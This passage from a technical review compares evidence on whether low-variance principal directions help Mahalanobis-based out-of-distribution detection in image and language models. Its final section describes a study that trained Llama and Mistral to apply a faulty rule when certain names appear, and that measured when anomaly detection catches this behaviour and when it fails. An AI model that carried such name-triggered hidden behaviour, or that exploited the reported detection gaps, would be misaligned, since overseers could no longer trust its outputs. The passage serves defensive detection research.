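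The size of the gains matters more than the count. On ImageNet they range from 1.7 to 7.8 points. On the other three ID sets, only one of the 18 averages rose by more than a point. Keeping or discarding the directions made almost no difference on those sets, so the results there don't show that the directions were harmful.

The pattern also fits the paper's explanation poorly. ImageNet is the most varied of the four ID sets and should leave the fewest directions unused, yet it had the largest gains. The paper did not compare the reduced distance with the relative distance or Mahalanobis++, both of which also improve detection on many ImageNet networks. Some of the gain may therefore come from correcting the same problem as those methods in a different way.

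On MIDOG, *MaRS* reached the opposite recommendation using a small ViT. As described earlier, it found that low-variance residual directions had larger ratios of OOD to ID deviation. It measured these ratios with one far-OOD set, but its own score, Mahalanobis++ and the plain PCA residual all reached at least 99.98% on the far-OOD sets, which left almost no room for improvement. On the near-OOD sets, where detection was harder, its score reached 83.43% and Mahalanobis++ reached 83.80%. Across its three medical datasets, however, dividing the autoencoder's residuals by their variances raised the average AUROC from 81.56% to 86.01%. The low-variance directions may be useful on some of these datasets, but neither paper gives strong evidence about them on MIDOG.

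Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) present a detector called PRISM in *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection*. PRISM scales the features from each of several layers to length 1, joins them, and applies PCA. Its score is the Mahalanobis distance inside the principal subspace multiplied by the squared length of the residual. The low-variance directions still contribute, but only through the residual's length, so a single badly estimated variance can't dominate the score. With the same settings on natural, medical and industrial images, PRISM had the best average AUROC of the methods compared.

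### Why the results differ from those of 2020

Part of the conflict comes from the studies' different cutoffs for low variance. Kamoi and Kobayashi counted every direction after the first nine as low-variance, and those nine held about 70% of the variance. *ReMaD* discards only the last 1% or 5%. Directions between these cutoffs count as low-variance in the first study but are retained in the second. If most of the signal lies there, both results can be right.

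The far-OOD sets for CIFAR-10 in *ReMaD* include the house numbers from the 2020 test, along with handwritten digits, textures and scenes. Without the last directions, AUROC was at least 99.39% on all three networks. So detecting such images with features from these much larger networks does not depend on the directions with the very lowest variance.

The cutoff can't explain the conflict with the defect detectors, because Rippel and colleagues also tried keeping only the top directions that together held 99% of the variance, and detection got worse. Sample size doesn't explain the conflict either. Their estimates of the smallest variances were much less reliable than those from ImageNet's 1.28 million training images. If estimation noise were the deciding factor, discarding low-variance directions should have helped the defect detector more than the ImageNet detector.

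The networks also differ in whether they had trained on the ID task. The ResNet from 2020 had learned to suppress variation within the CIFAR-10 classes, while CLIP's training did not particularly encourage this. That would explain why low-variance directions helped with the ResNet and not with CLIP. It would not explain why they were very useful with the EfficientNet used for defects, which had never trained on the products. The ViT trained on ImageNet-21K is a less clear case because it had not been fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K, but ImageNet-21K contains most of the same classes.

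The kind of OOD input may matter more. A scratched screw probably resembles good screws along the directions in which they normally vary and differs in some detail that is nearly constant among them. A photograph of an unfamiliar animal can differ from the ID images in its main content, which large-variance directions are more likely to describe. This is a plausible reading of the results, but none of these studies tested it by changing only the OOD data.

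Krumpl and colleagues changed only the OOD data in a related test of which network layers are most useful. They learned weights for combining Mahalanobis distances from four depths and repeated this with different OOD sets. On ImageNet, even the two near-OOD sets, SSB-hard and NINCO, led to different weights. If the best layers depend this much on the OOD set, the best directions within a layer may depend on it too.

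### Language models

In *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*, Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues (2021) present evidence that the 2020 pattern extends to text. They used CLINC150, a collection of requests to a digital assistant. Its 150 ID classes are things the assistant can do, such as reporting the weather, and its OOD requests ask for something else. They split the Mahalanobis distance by principal direction, as Kamoi and Kobayashi did, and plotted the terms $y_i^2/\lambda_i$ for every test request.

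With features from the language model RoBERTa, OOD requests stood out in the directions after the 150th. But this happened only after fine-tuning on the ID classes. It didn't happen with the original RoBERTa, or with a smaller convolutional network that had trained on the same classes. (The caption to their plot describes the later terms as lower for OOD requests, but that would be hard to reconcile with their text or with how well the distance detected these requests.)

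Fine-tuning had gathered each class into a tight cluster. The cosine similarity between a request and its class mean averaged 0.96, and the class means were almost perpendicular to one another. The differences between 150 class means span at most 149 dimensions, so most of the variance lies in the first 149 directions. An OOD request can stand out in the rest. This supports the idea that training on the ID classes creates the low-variance signal, although the convolutional network shows that such training isn't always enough.

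On the fine-tuned RoBERTa, the full Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of 98.4%. Leaving out the first directions or ignoring the class labels made little difference, while Euclidean distance did much worse. The marginal distance, which ignores the labels, also degraded less with smaller training sets. All of these findings match the 2020 results on images.

RoBERTa is small and old by current standards, and unlike today's chatbots, it doesn't generate text. No one seems to have run a comparable test of the first and last directions on large generative models, so the direct evidence on modern networks comes from images. *EigenTrack* (2025) tracks how the whole spectrum of variances in a language model's activations (its internal features) changes as the model generates text, but it doesn't show which ID directions reveal an unfamiliar input.

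Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, applied the Mahalanobis distance to two generative models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They trained the models to answer correctly when the prompt contained a name from one group and to use a faulty rule when it contained a name from another. They fitted the detector on easy questions with names from the first group, then tested whether it detected the faulty behaviour on harder questions with new names.

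The average AUROC was 74.1% for Llama and 81.6% for Mistral, but varied greatly between tasks. For Llama, it was 92.5% on addition and 51.3% on questions about which hemisphere a city is in, a task on which the model had not properly learned the faulty behaviour. Johnston and colleagues also tried a version restricted to the top principal components but did not report separate results for it.

One of their measurements gives weak evidence that the signal is not confined to low-variance directions. They divided the squared distance between the average activations for normal and faulty behaviour by the total variance of the activations, and no detector did well when this ratio was below 0.01. A difference confined to low-variance directions could give a ratio that small and still produce a large Mahalanobis distance, but they found no case of this. The evidence is weak because the models may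 have behaved almost the same way in both conditions when the ratio was low.
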